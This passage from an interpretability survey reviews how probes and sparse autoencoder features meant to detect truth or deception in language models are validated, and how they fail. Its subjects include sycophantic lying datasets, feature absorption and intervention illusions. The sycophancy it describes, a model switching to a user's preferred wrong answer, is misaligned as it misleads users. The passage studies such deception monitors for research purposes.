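Ying and colleagues added two datasets in which the truth differs from what the user expects. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions without a user biography, then repeated them with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For the expectation-inverted set, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so they counted true ones as lies.

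In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the main model, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on some earlier tests of deception. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, their AUROC fell to about 0.55.

Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe by how well probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, so those transfer scores are somewhat inflated. They did not use the two sets of lies to make that choice.

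A probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC close to 0 on the expectation-inverted set, because its labels reverse the usual ones. The probes scored 0.55, so they followed neither the literal truth of the statements nor the user's expectations. A probe trained on this set scored 0.28 on ordinary truth, as one might expect from training on reversed labels.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist, but that training on one domain fails to isolate them. They propose that truth directions range from those that work in every domain to those that work in only one. To find the domain-specific ones, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on each domain. These probes were accurate in their own domain but close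 to chance elsewhere.

A probe trained jointly on several domains can, however, succeed on all of them without finding one shared concept. Suppose ordinary truth affects only the first axis and sycophantic lying affects only the second. The direction (1, 1) then detects both, because it adds two separate detectors. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. They recommend training on data that is as diverse as possible, and warn that a new type of deception may still escape detection. A stricter test would be to leave one domain out of the joint training and see whether the probe still worked on it.

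The covariance-weighted cosine introduced earlier, which equals the correlation between two probes' scores, explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. This supports comparing scores instead of angles, but the comparison still requires labelled data from the new domain to produce one of the two probes.

Transfer also depended on whether the model had been trained as a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, and 0.62 in the chat version. A researcher who validates a direction on a base model should therefore test it again on the chat version.

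Vicidomini's unsupervised direction also scored lower on mixed data. On one set of 250 pairs it scored 0.792, compared with 0.854 for a labelled probe. On a mixture of that source and TruthfulQA, the unsupervised direction fell to 0.638 and the labelled probe only to 0.841. The labelled probe could combine several directions, while the unsupervised search had to fit all the data with one.

### More layers and harder statements

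Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and finds that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated.

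Probes trained on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they transferred well to negated sentences. Someone who chose a layer by its accuracy on affirmative statements could easily pick layer 4 and get a direction that reverses on negated ones.

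The study also tested labelled probes on harder statements, using nine tasks. The factual tasks ranged from checking a single fact to counting how many cities in a list are in a given country. The arithmetic tasks had one, two or three operations.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One operation ("37 + 15 = 52") | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Two operations | Three operations | below 0.65 |
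| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |

A probe could therefore transfer from arithmetic to geography and still fail on slightly longer arithmetic. In the two-city task, the model can check two facts without counting, a shortcut that the five-city task lacks. The 0.82 shows that the activations contained information about the right answer for five cities, but the direction learned from two cities missed most of it.

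Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the failure. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and a stronger model might complete the intermediate steps before the final token. The results are still a reason to doubt a direction that was validated on easy facts but will be used to check difficult claims.

Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the directions. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular, and probes trained without it lost accuracy sharply at some layers when tested with it. But for probes trained on one-operation arithmetic and tested on simple facts, adding the question raised the score from 0.96 to 1.0. A validation result therefore applies to the combination of direction and prompt that was tested.

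### Sentences that should make no difference

Schouten and colleagues placed other sentences before the statement under test. For example, before the statement that days in New York are shortest in December, they put a sentence affirming or denying that December falls in New York's winter. A false premise should not change a score for truth in the real world, but it should change a score for truth within the text. An irrelevant sentence or a string of random characters should not change either score.

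They calculated an error by dividing the effect of each piece of irrelevant text by the effect of the relevant premise. For example, if the relevant premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and random characters raise it from 0.5 to 0.65, the error is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. An error of 1 means that the irrelevant text changes the probability as much as the relevant premise does.

On science questions with Llama2-7b, a labelled probe trained without premises was 93% accurate. Its average error was 1.04 when random characters preceded the statement and 0.90 when unrelated premises did. Training with premises reduced these errors to 0.52 and 0.58, partly because the relevant premise then had a larger effect. The CCS variant was less accurate but had similar average errors. High accuracy on single statements is therefore weak evidence of how a score will behave in a long conversation, where most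 of the preceding text may be irrelevant to the statement.

### Testing the name of a feature

Held-out texts can also test the name of a sparse autoencoder feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a name moderately supported if it correctly predicts the feature's activity on unseen texts, both those that fit the name and those that do not. For stronger evidence, they want the tests to include near misses (texts that resemble the positive examples but lack the named property) and the name to distinguish the feature from similar ones.

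Take the earlier example of a feature named "true statements" that might really respond to the style of an encyclopaedia, and suppose that tests gave these results:

| Test texts | Fits the name? | Share on which the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences in the style of an encyclopaedia | yes | 90% |
| True sentences from casual messages | yes | 10% |
| Lines from recipes | no | 5% |
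| False sentences in the style of an encyclopaedia | no | 80% |

For a feature that is either on or off, the AUROC is ½(1 + a − b), where a is the share of positives that activate it and b the share of negatives. Comparing true encyclopaedia sentences with recipes gives 0.925, which makes the name look accurate, but comparing them with false encyclopaedia sentences gives 0.55. The casual messages also show that the name is wrong, because they fit it but rarely activate the feature.

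The test texts should vary in every respect that the feature's name implies is irrelevant. A feature for true statements should still respond to them when the vocabulary changes, which a feature for the word "true" need not do. It also helps to check whether the name predicts the activity of unrelated features. If "statements about science" predicts the activity of forty different features equally well, it does not identify any of them.

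Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a name given to a neuron based on one dataset can fit other datasets badly. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In Quora questions, the top sentences asked what songs mean. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the examples were about people taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

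To find out how common this was, the researchers collected the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, plus 29 sets of ten random sentences. Annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found one for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

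A random direction can look meaningful because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the group of neighbours furthest along a given direction differs between datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions that followed a pattern consistently, but only within one dataset. In 27% of the neuron–word pairs they examined, the word's frequency in novels rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. Only 7% of pairs showed such a pattern both in novels and in the question-answering passages from Wikipedia. A truth direction might similarly rank encyclopaedia sentences by truth but casual messages by something else, such as politeness.

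## Separating the concept from correlated attributes

Psychologists in the 1950s had a similar problem with personality tests. An anxiety test gives each person a score, but there is no record of people's true anxiety to check the score against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described how to gather evidence that such a score measures the intended attribute. They called the attribute a construct, and held that an investigator must consider construct validity whenever no single criterion fully defines the construct.

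In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough to use the test for predicting sweat, but not to call it a measure of anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. The test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations with class and career aims make ambition an unlikely explanation. A good AUROC for a truth direction is like the first correlation, and a researcher needs results like the others to rule out that the direction tracks common belief.

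A measure can also turn out to be better than the criterion first used to check it. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, but it proved more consistent than touch. For example, it gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. A truth direction might likewise become more reliable than human labels, but showing this would require evidence of a similar regularity, not just disagreement with the labels.

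### Two concepts and two methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguished convergent from discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same concept, and discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement with measures of other concepts. They argued that researchers need to measure at least two concepts, using at least two methods, because every score reflects both the concept and the way of measuring it.

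Their review of published data shows how much the measurement method can affect correlations. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. Two directions found with the same prompt template could similarly agree because they share the template.

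For a truth direction, the second concept could be common belief. The first method could be to search for a direction using contrast pairs, once with a prompt about what is true and once with a prompt about what most people believe. The second method could be to ask the model in fresh conversations what is true and what most people believe, and record its written answers. The table gives two invented sets of correlations.

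| Scores compared | What they share | Supports "truth" | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth direction and truth answers | concept | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Belief direction and belief answers | concept | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Truth direction and belief direction | method | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Truth answers and belief answers | method | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Truth direction and belief answers | neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Belief direction and truth answers | neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |

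Campbell and Fiske wanted the correlations in the top two rows to be well above zero, higher than those in the bottom two rows, and preferably higher than those in the middle two. The first set meets all three conditions. In the second set, the truth direction has a respectable correlation of 0.50 with the truth answers, but it correlates equally well with the belief answers and nearly duplicates the belief direction. A researcher who looked only at the top row would miss both problems. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the concepts to be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them, but checking this fourth condition requires at least three concepts.

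Truth and common belief should correlate somewhat, since most common beliefs are true. The two methods are also not fully independent, because the activations and the written answers come from the same model. If the model has learned a popular mistake, both methods may reproduce it. Answers from a reference book would be a more independent check for the questions it covers.

### Something extra and something missing

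Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two main threats to construct validity. Construct-irrelevant variance means the score also measures something outside the concept, as when a history exam partly measures reading speed. Construct underrepresentation means the score misses part of the concept, as when a maths exam contains only algebra. Messick thought both were present in every assessment. A truth score could have both problems if it rises when an astronomer in the prompt agrees with a statement and also fails to respond to negated statements.

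Whether an attribute is irrelevant depends on how the concept is defined. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, high scores for misleading but true statements reflect an irrelevant attribute if the direction is supposed to measure falsehood, but not if it is supposed to measure deception.

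### Editing one attribute at a time

Klein measured the extra part of a score by editing texts. The earlier scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every true statement above every false one, but T + 0.5N also rises when the astronomer agrees. If the astronomer agrees with half of each group, T + 0.5N averages 1.25 for true statements and 0.25 for false ones, a gap of 1. An edit that changes only the astronomer's opinion doesn't change T, but it changes T + 0.5N by 0.5, half the gap.

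The experiments used four pairs of attributes and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes across different layers and settings. In the main training data, the nuisance attribute matched the target in 90% of examples. For instance, 90% of the restaurant reviews that praised the service also praised the food.

People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model proposed or wrote the others. Two language-model judges then compared each pair of texts without being told which one was edited, and Klein kept an edit only if both accepted it. The judges often disagreed, but the filter helped. On a set of restaurant reviews with human labels, 94% of accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all judged edits. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved the scores by 1–6% of the gap.

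The table covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's. It gives the average shift when an edit changed only the nuisance attribute, as a percentage of the gap between the two target classes.

| Target | Nuisance attribute | Edits accepted | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 41% | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% | 9–42% | 11–33% |
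| Sentiment of a product review | First person ("I", "my") | 68% | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Sentiment of a product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 58% | 3–12% | 2–11% |

So equally accurate probes could differ several-fold in sensitivity. Accuracy also did not predict sensitivity among the wider group of competitive probes, where the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 depending on the setting and model. Editing the target did not separate good probes from bad ones either, because every near-best service probe responded by 84–119% of the gap when an edit changed the opinion of the service. Their responses to edits about the food ranged from −10% to 89%. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the probes had convergent evidence but lacked discriminant evidence.

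In ordinary product reviews, first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. But in the two product-review settings, Klein made both features equally correlated with sentiment in the training data, and the probes relied on first-person words at least as much as on negation. The probes' sensitivity therefore depended more on the correlation in the training sample than on the one in ordinary language.

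Training on data without the correlation removed most of the average shift. For near-best probes on the biographies and product reviews, the remaining average shift was at most 8% of the gap. In the restaurant reviews, some shifts remained but partly cancelled out in the average. On Qwen, the median shift was 7% when increases and decreases could cancel, but 25% when they could not. The service and food directions also had cosine similarities of 0.65–0.83 in the activations, so changing one opinion tends to move an activation along the other's direction too.

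If the concept and a nuisance attribute are correlated in the only data available, a researcher can choose among probes by their AUROC on conflicting cases, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. Klein compared this with choosing the most accurate probe overall. Klein also tested a family of probes that first removed the directions along which activations varied with the nuisance attribute. The table gives the shifts on Qwen.

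| Setting | Most accurate probe | Best on conflicting cases | Same, with the extra family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 69% | 54% | 34% |
| Occupation and gender | 22% | 13% | 3% |
| Sentiment and first person | 17% | 11% | 7% |
| Sentiment and negation | 4% | 4% | 0% |

AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. The probe has to do well on the other cases as well as the conflicting ones. In conflicting cases, food quality (N) is always the opposite of service quality (T), so a score that only measured "bad food" would get a perfect AUROC for service.

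### Edits for directions found without labels

All of Klein's probes were supervised, and the experiments did not include sparse autoencoder features. The edits can test any score, though, whatever search produced it. In the earlier example with two axes, truth took the values ±1 and the character's opinion ±2. Suppose the character is right 90% of the time about both true and false statements. The first principal component is then about (0.40, 0.92), so the score is

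s = 0.40 × truth + 0.92 × opinion.

| Truth | Character's opinion | Share of statements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 45% | 2.23 |
| true | false | 5% | −1.44 |
| false | true | 5% | 1.44 |
| false | false | 45% | −2.23 |

The AUROC for truth is 0.99 because a true statement scores below a false one only when the character is wrong about both. But changing the character's opinion alone moves the score by 3.67, compared with 0.80 for changing the truth alone. By Klein's measure, the shift from opinion is about 460% of the gap from truth. On cases where the character's opinion conflicts with the truth, the AUROC is 0.

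Decorrelated data corrects a supervised probe, but it only exposes the error in an unsupervised search. The probe can use its labels to learn to ignore an attribute that no longer predicts them. An unsupervised search still follows the more salient attribute, as it did when Farquhar and colleagues chose Alice's opinion at random. If the character is right only half the time, as in the original example, a direction that tracks the character's opinion has an AUROC of 0.5 for truth, though measuring this takes some labels.

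Some attributes are also hard to edit. A researcher can replace the Ptolemaic astronomer with a modern one without changing the question, but cannot change how many people believe a statement by rewording the prompt. To separate truth from common belief, a researcher can instead collect true statements that most people reject and false statements that most people accept. Klein's results cover only the attributes that the edits changed, so a probe that passes may still depend on an attribute nobody has considered.

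### Is the answer correct, or just easy to predict?

Some probes are meant to predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Such a probe may instead track correlated attributes, such as the difficulty of the question or the model's confidence. One check is to predict correctness from these attributes alone, then measure how much adding the activations improves the prediction.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used question categories with accuracies of 62%, 33% and 20%, so the category alone was a strong predictor of whether an answer would be right. A probe on the activations beat the best prediction from the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

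A probe may score well yet add little to other predictors. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. On Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Activations predicted errors better on this task than on multiple-choice questions, but adding them to the other predictors raised the AUROC by only 0.002, compared with 0.029 for multiple choice.

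Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with activations from early in a model's reasoning. Across different questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included difficulty. They could still separate right and wrong answers to the same question, so they encoded more than difficulty.

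A direction can also track whether an answer is present rather than whether it is correct. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) compared two directions, each calculated from 50 labelled four-option science questions. The first was the average displacement from a question with no answer to the same question with the correct answer. The second was the average displacement from wrong answers to the correct one. On Gemma-2-2B, the second direction identified the correct option 66.5% of the time, while the first did so only 27.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

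The first direction was still more consistent from question to question, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 compared with 10 for the second. Adding any answer changes the activations in much the same way, and this change hides the smaller difference between right and wrong answers. Contrast pairs avoid this problem because both halves contain an answer. However, the two directions are not always distinct. At one layer of one model, they almost coincided and both did fairly well.

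Subtracting wrong answers does not rule out that the direction tracks the answer the model prefers instead of the correct one. Armstrong and colleagues argue that activations contain more information about correctness than the output uses. On TruthfulQA, a direction calculated from 50 of its questions picked the right answer 72–81% of the time across five models, while the answer the model rated most probable was right 29–40% of the time, so the direction was not just tracking the model's preference. But on the three smallest models, a direction calculated from science questions gained only 5–13 points over the model's preference on TruthfulQA, compared with 38–45 points for the direction calculated from TruthfulQA. Much of the gain could therefore come from something specific to that dataset, such as the wording of its correct answers. Questions that the model gets wrong can help distinguish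 correctness from preference, because a direction for correctness should favour the right answer on them, while a direction for the model's preference should favour the wrong one.

The second kind of direction may be easier to find, because a model must encode its decisions somewhere in its activations, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out about refusals. The model need not represent correctness, which is a relation between its output and the world.

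### Statements that are neither true nor false

A score that runs from false to true has no obvious place for a statement the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tested such statements using invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The experiments covered 16 models and statements about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words.

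The paper lists five criteria for a truth probe: correlation, generalisation, manipulation, locality and selectivity. The main results concern the first four. Correlation means that the probe works on new statements about the same subject, and generalisation means that it works on other subjects. Manipulation means that changing the activations along the direction affects the output, and locality means that the change mainly affects the relevant words.

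Three of the probes had learned only to separate true from false. The researchers added conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of one, so that these probes could abstain. A statement counted as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label. The probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. This counts against reading their scores as the model's degree of belief, since a model should have no firm belief about Staakess. A middling score would also have been ambiguous, because either the model could be uncertain or the probe could work badly.

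Probes trained on all three classes did substantially better. The best one read every token instead of only the last, and it also performed best on new subjects. However, a probe for "neither" might also track a correlated attribute, such as unfamiliar names or odd spellings, which the invented statements share. The paper acknowledges that these statements need further validation as substitutes for missing knowledge. Statements about real but obscure cities, or about real events from after the model's training, would be a harder test.

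The paper also concludes that the model does not encode truth and falsehood as opposites, because the directions for "true" and "false" had a cosine well above −1. The third class, invented statements, could account for part of this. For example, if true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), then true and false are exact opposites. The direction from the average of the other two groups to the true group is (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding direction for the false group is (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine is −0.8 rather than −1 because both directions also point away from the invented statements. The result is therefore better evidence for a third signal than for an asymmetry between true and false.

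### Features with gaps

Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders is a clear example of a score that misses part of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. One feature in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B seemed to mean "starts with S". In one test prompt, it was active on every word beginning with S except "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

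The "short" feature's cosine similarity to a labelled probe for "starts with S" was only about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first letter. Removing it made the model much less likely to name the right letter. Removing only the part of it that did not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

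This happens because of the penalty on active features, which also favoured one mixed feature over separate ones for truth and opinion. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" always has both, so its activation is p + c. Two separate features give a penalty of 2, while a single feature along (p + c)/√2 rebuilds the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature, which leaves "starts with S" inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. The autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly, but a gap appeared when one of them could occur only together with another.

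"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every autoencoder it tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. The paper warns that absorption matters most when a feature must catch every case, as with bias or deception. For example, a feature for false statements might not activate on false statements about prices because a narrower feature activates instead.

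Ordinary accuracy figures can hide a group of cases that a feature consistently misses. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes a feature that is active on 95% of words starting with S but fails on an arbitrary 5%. If it is never active on other words, its AUROC is ½(1 + 0.95 − 0) = 0.975. A monitor for false statements with the same error rates would also have an AUROC of 0.975, but if the 5% it missed were all the false statements about prices, it would catch none of them.

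Finding the cases that a feature misses requires a second measure of the same concept. Chanin and colleagues used a labelled probe to find words that the main feature missed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. It counts a case as full absorption when the main features are all inactive and another feature supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe's direction. The labels for deception are in doubt, and nobody has a probe for it as reliable as one for first letters.

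The penalty can also produce the opposite error. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for cases in which the autoencoder learns one shared feature for "fruit" and loses the difference between apples and bananas. Suppose k kinds are present at once, each with a distinctive part of size α. Using the shared feature saves k − 1 penalties of λ but adds a reconstruction error of kα², so it pays when

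λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With two kinds and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Above it, a feature for "false statements" could cover lies, jokes and honest mistakes.

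## Intervening on the direction

A score can match the truth in every test on new or edited texts without affecting the model's output. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it while the model is running and check whether the output changes. They can remove the direction, add more of it, or swap its value between two texts.

### Removing, adding and swapping

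Let h be an activation and v a vector of length 1 along the direction, so that v · h is the text's score. Removing the direction subtracts that part of the activation:

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the direction:

h′ = h + αv.

Swapping, which researchers call activation patching, runs the model on text B but gives the activation the score it had on text A:

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v.

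This example uses two axes like those in the earlier example, with truth as ±1 and the astronomer's opinion as ±2. Statement B is true and the astronomer accepts it, so its activation is (1, 2). Statement A is false and the astronomer rejects it, so its activation is (−1, −2). The table shows three interventions on B along the truth direction, (1, 0).

| Intervention | New activation for B | What it tests |
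|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | (0, 2) | Necessity: does the model need this part of the activation to give its answer? |
| Add it with α = −2 | (−1, 2) | Sufficiency: is a change along this direction enough to change the answer? |
| Swap in the value from A | (−1, 2) | Sufficiency, with a value that occurs naturally |

A third property, specificity, means that the intervention changes only the outputs that depend on the concept. Removing truth from the example shouldn't affect the model's answer to "Does the astronomer accept this?"

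Each intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that removing a feature the model normally uses may not change its answer, because redundant pathways can carry the same information. Removal also sets the score to zero, which may be an unusual value. If every text scores between 5 and 7, replacing the score with the average, 6, removes the differences between texts but keeps the score in its usual range. Steering can also produce unusual activations if α is large enough. Swapping avoids extreme scores, but A's score may never occur naturally with the rest of B's activation.

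### Controls

Almost any large change to the activations will alter some answers, so an effect means little without a comparison. Researchers usually compare against random directions, but removing a single random direction may change the activations too little for a fair comparison. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared length on average, while a direction found by principal component analysis may account for several per cent. The researcher should therefore match the size of the change, for example by removing more random directions or by moving the activations the same distance along every direction compared.

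The output also has to stay coherent. If a model that should answer "True" or "False" starts producing fragments of other text, the intervention has damaged the model, and a changed answer is not evidence that the direction tracks truth. Testing the model on unrelated tasks can reveal subtler damage. For example, removing a truth direction shouldn't make the model worse at spelling.

With sparse autoencoders, some of the damage can come from the autoencoder itself. It rebuilds an activation as c + Dz, which leaves an error e = h − (c + Dz). If a researcher changes the feature values from z to z′ and gives the model c + Dz′, the edit also deletes e. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back:

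h′ = c + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 1), the autoencoder rebuilds it as (3, 4, 0), and a feature on the first axis has the value 3. Setting that feature to zero without restoring the error gives (0, 4, 0). Restoring the error gives (0, 4, 1), which differs from the original only where the researcher meant to change it. An easy check is to make no edit (z′ = z), since the second formula then returns the original activation exactly.

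### Amnesic probing and the first truth interventions

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue the information in activations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT needed such information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT had predicted the right word 94% of the time before any removal. They measured how often it still did so afterwards, and compared this with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

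| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

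Probe accuracy for a property had almost no correlation with how much removing that property worsened BERT's word predictions. Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers.

The random control matters in the top row, where removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the directions for grammatical relations. The fall from 94% to 7% is therefore not strong evidence that BERT depends on grammatical relations. Both removals took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct grammatical relations and retrained the layers after the removal. Accuracy recovered only to 74%,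 so the removal had taken out other information too. The result for the 12 parts of speech is more convincing, because removing random directions lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, and supplying the correct labels after the targeted removal fully restored accuracy.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) later used visualisations, probes and interventions to study truth, and concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. They also introduced mass-mean probing, which takes the direction from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones, and found that it identified truth directions better than other linear probes. They used labelled statements to find their directions, though. Intervening on an unsupervised direction can show that the model uses it, but the researcher still has to find out what it tracks.

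### A swap that works by a different route

Even a successful swap may not show how the model normally produces its answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first hidden value is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

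A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third value alone. With an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Swapping the score from the second run into the first gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has exactly the desired effect, although the network normally passes nothing through the dormant value. The two scores differ because the disconnected value differs between the runs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant value.

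Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, the right continuation is "Mary". The model has to identify which name came first and which is repeated. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions for the order of the names. DAS adjusts a direction until swapping along it has the intended effect on the output.

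They searched inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means having no effect on three attention heads that copy the right name. The middle column gives the reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

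| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The MLP's whole hidden activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

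In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole activation, which includes everything along that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which is hard to explain if the swap works by changing something the model learned to store there.

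The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every update to a token's activation passes through it, so the information from earlier components cannot bypass the swap.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about how activations are arranged. Activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer discards, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part.

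Their main example is the third hidden value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the component along the remainder for an input of 1 is replaced with the one for an input of 5, the output is only 1.8. The good direction would therefore look illusory by the test Makelov and colleagues proposed.

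The 1.8 comes from using the remainder at its reduced length, but the swap formula requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the good direction passes, but so does the illusory one. The tiny network's single output depends on the hidden values along only one line, so both directions have the same remainder after rescaling, and the test cannot distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden values swaps the two directions. They argue that this doesn't apply to GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

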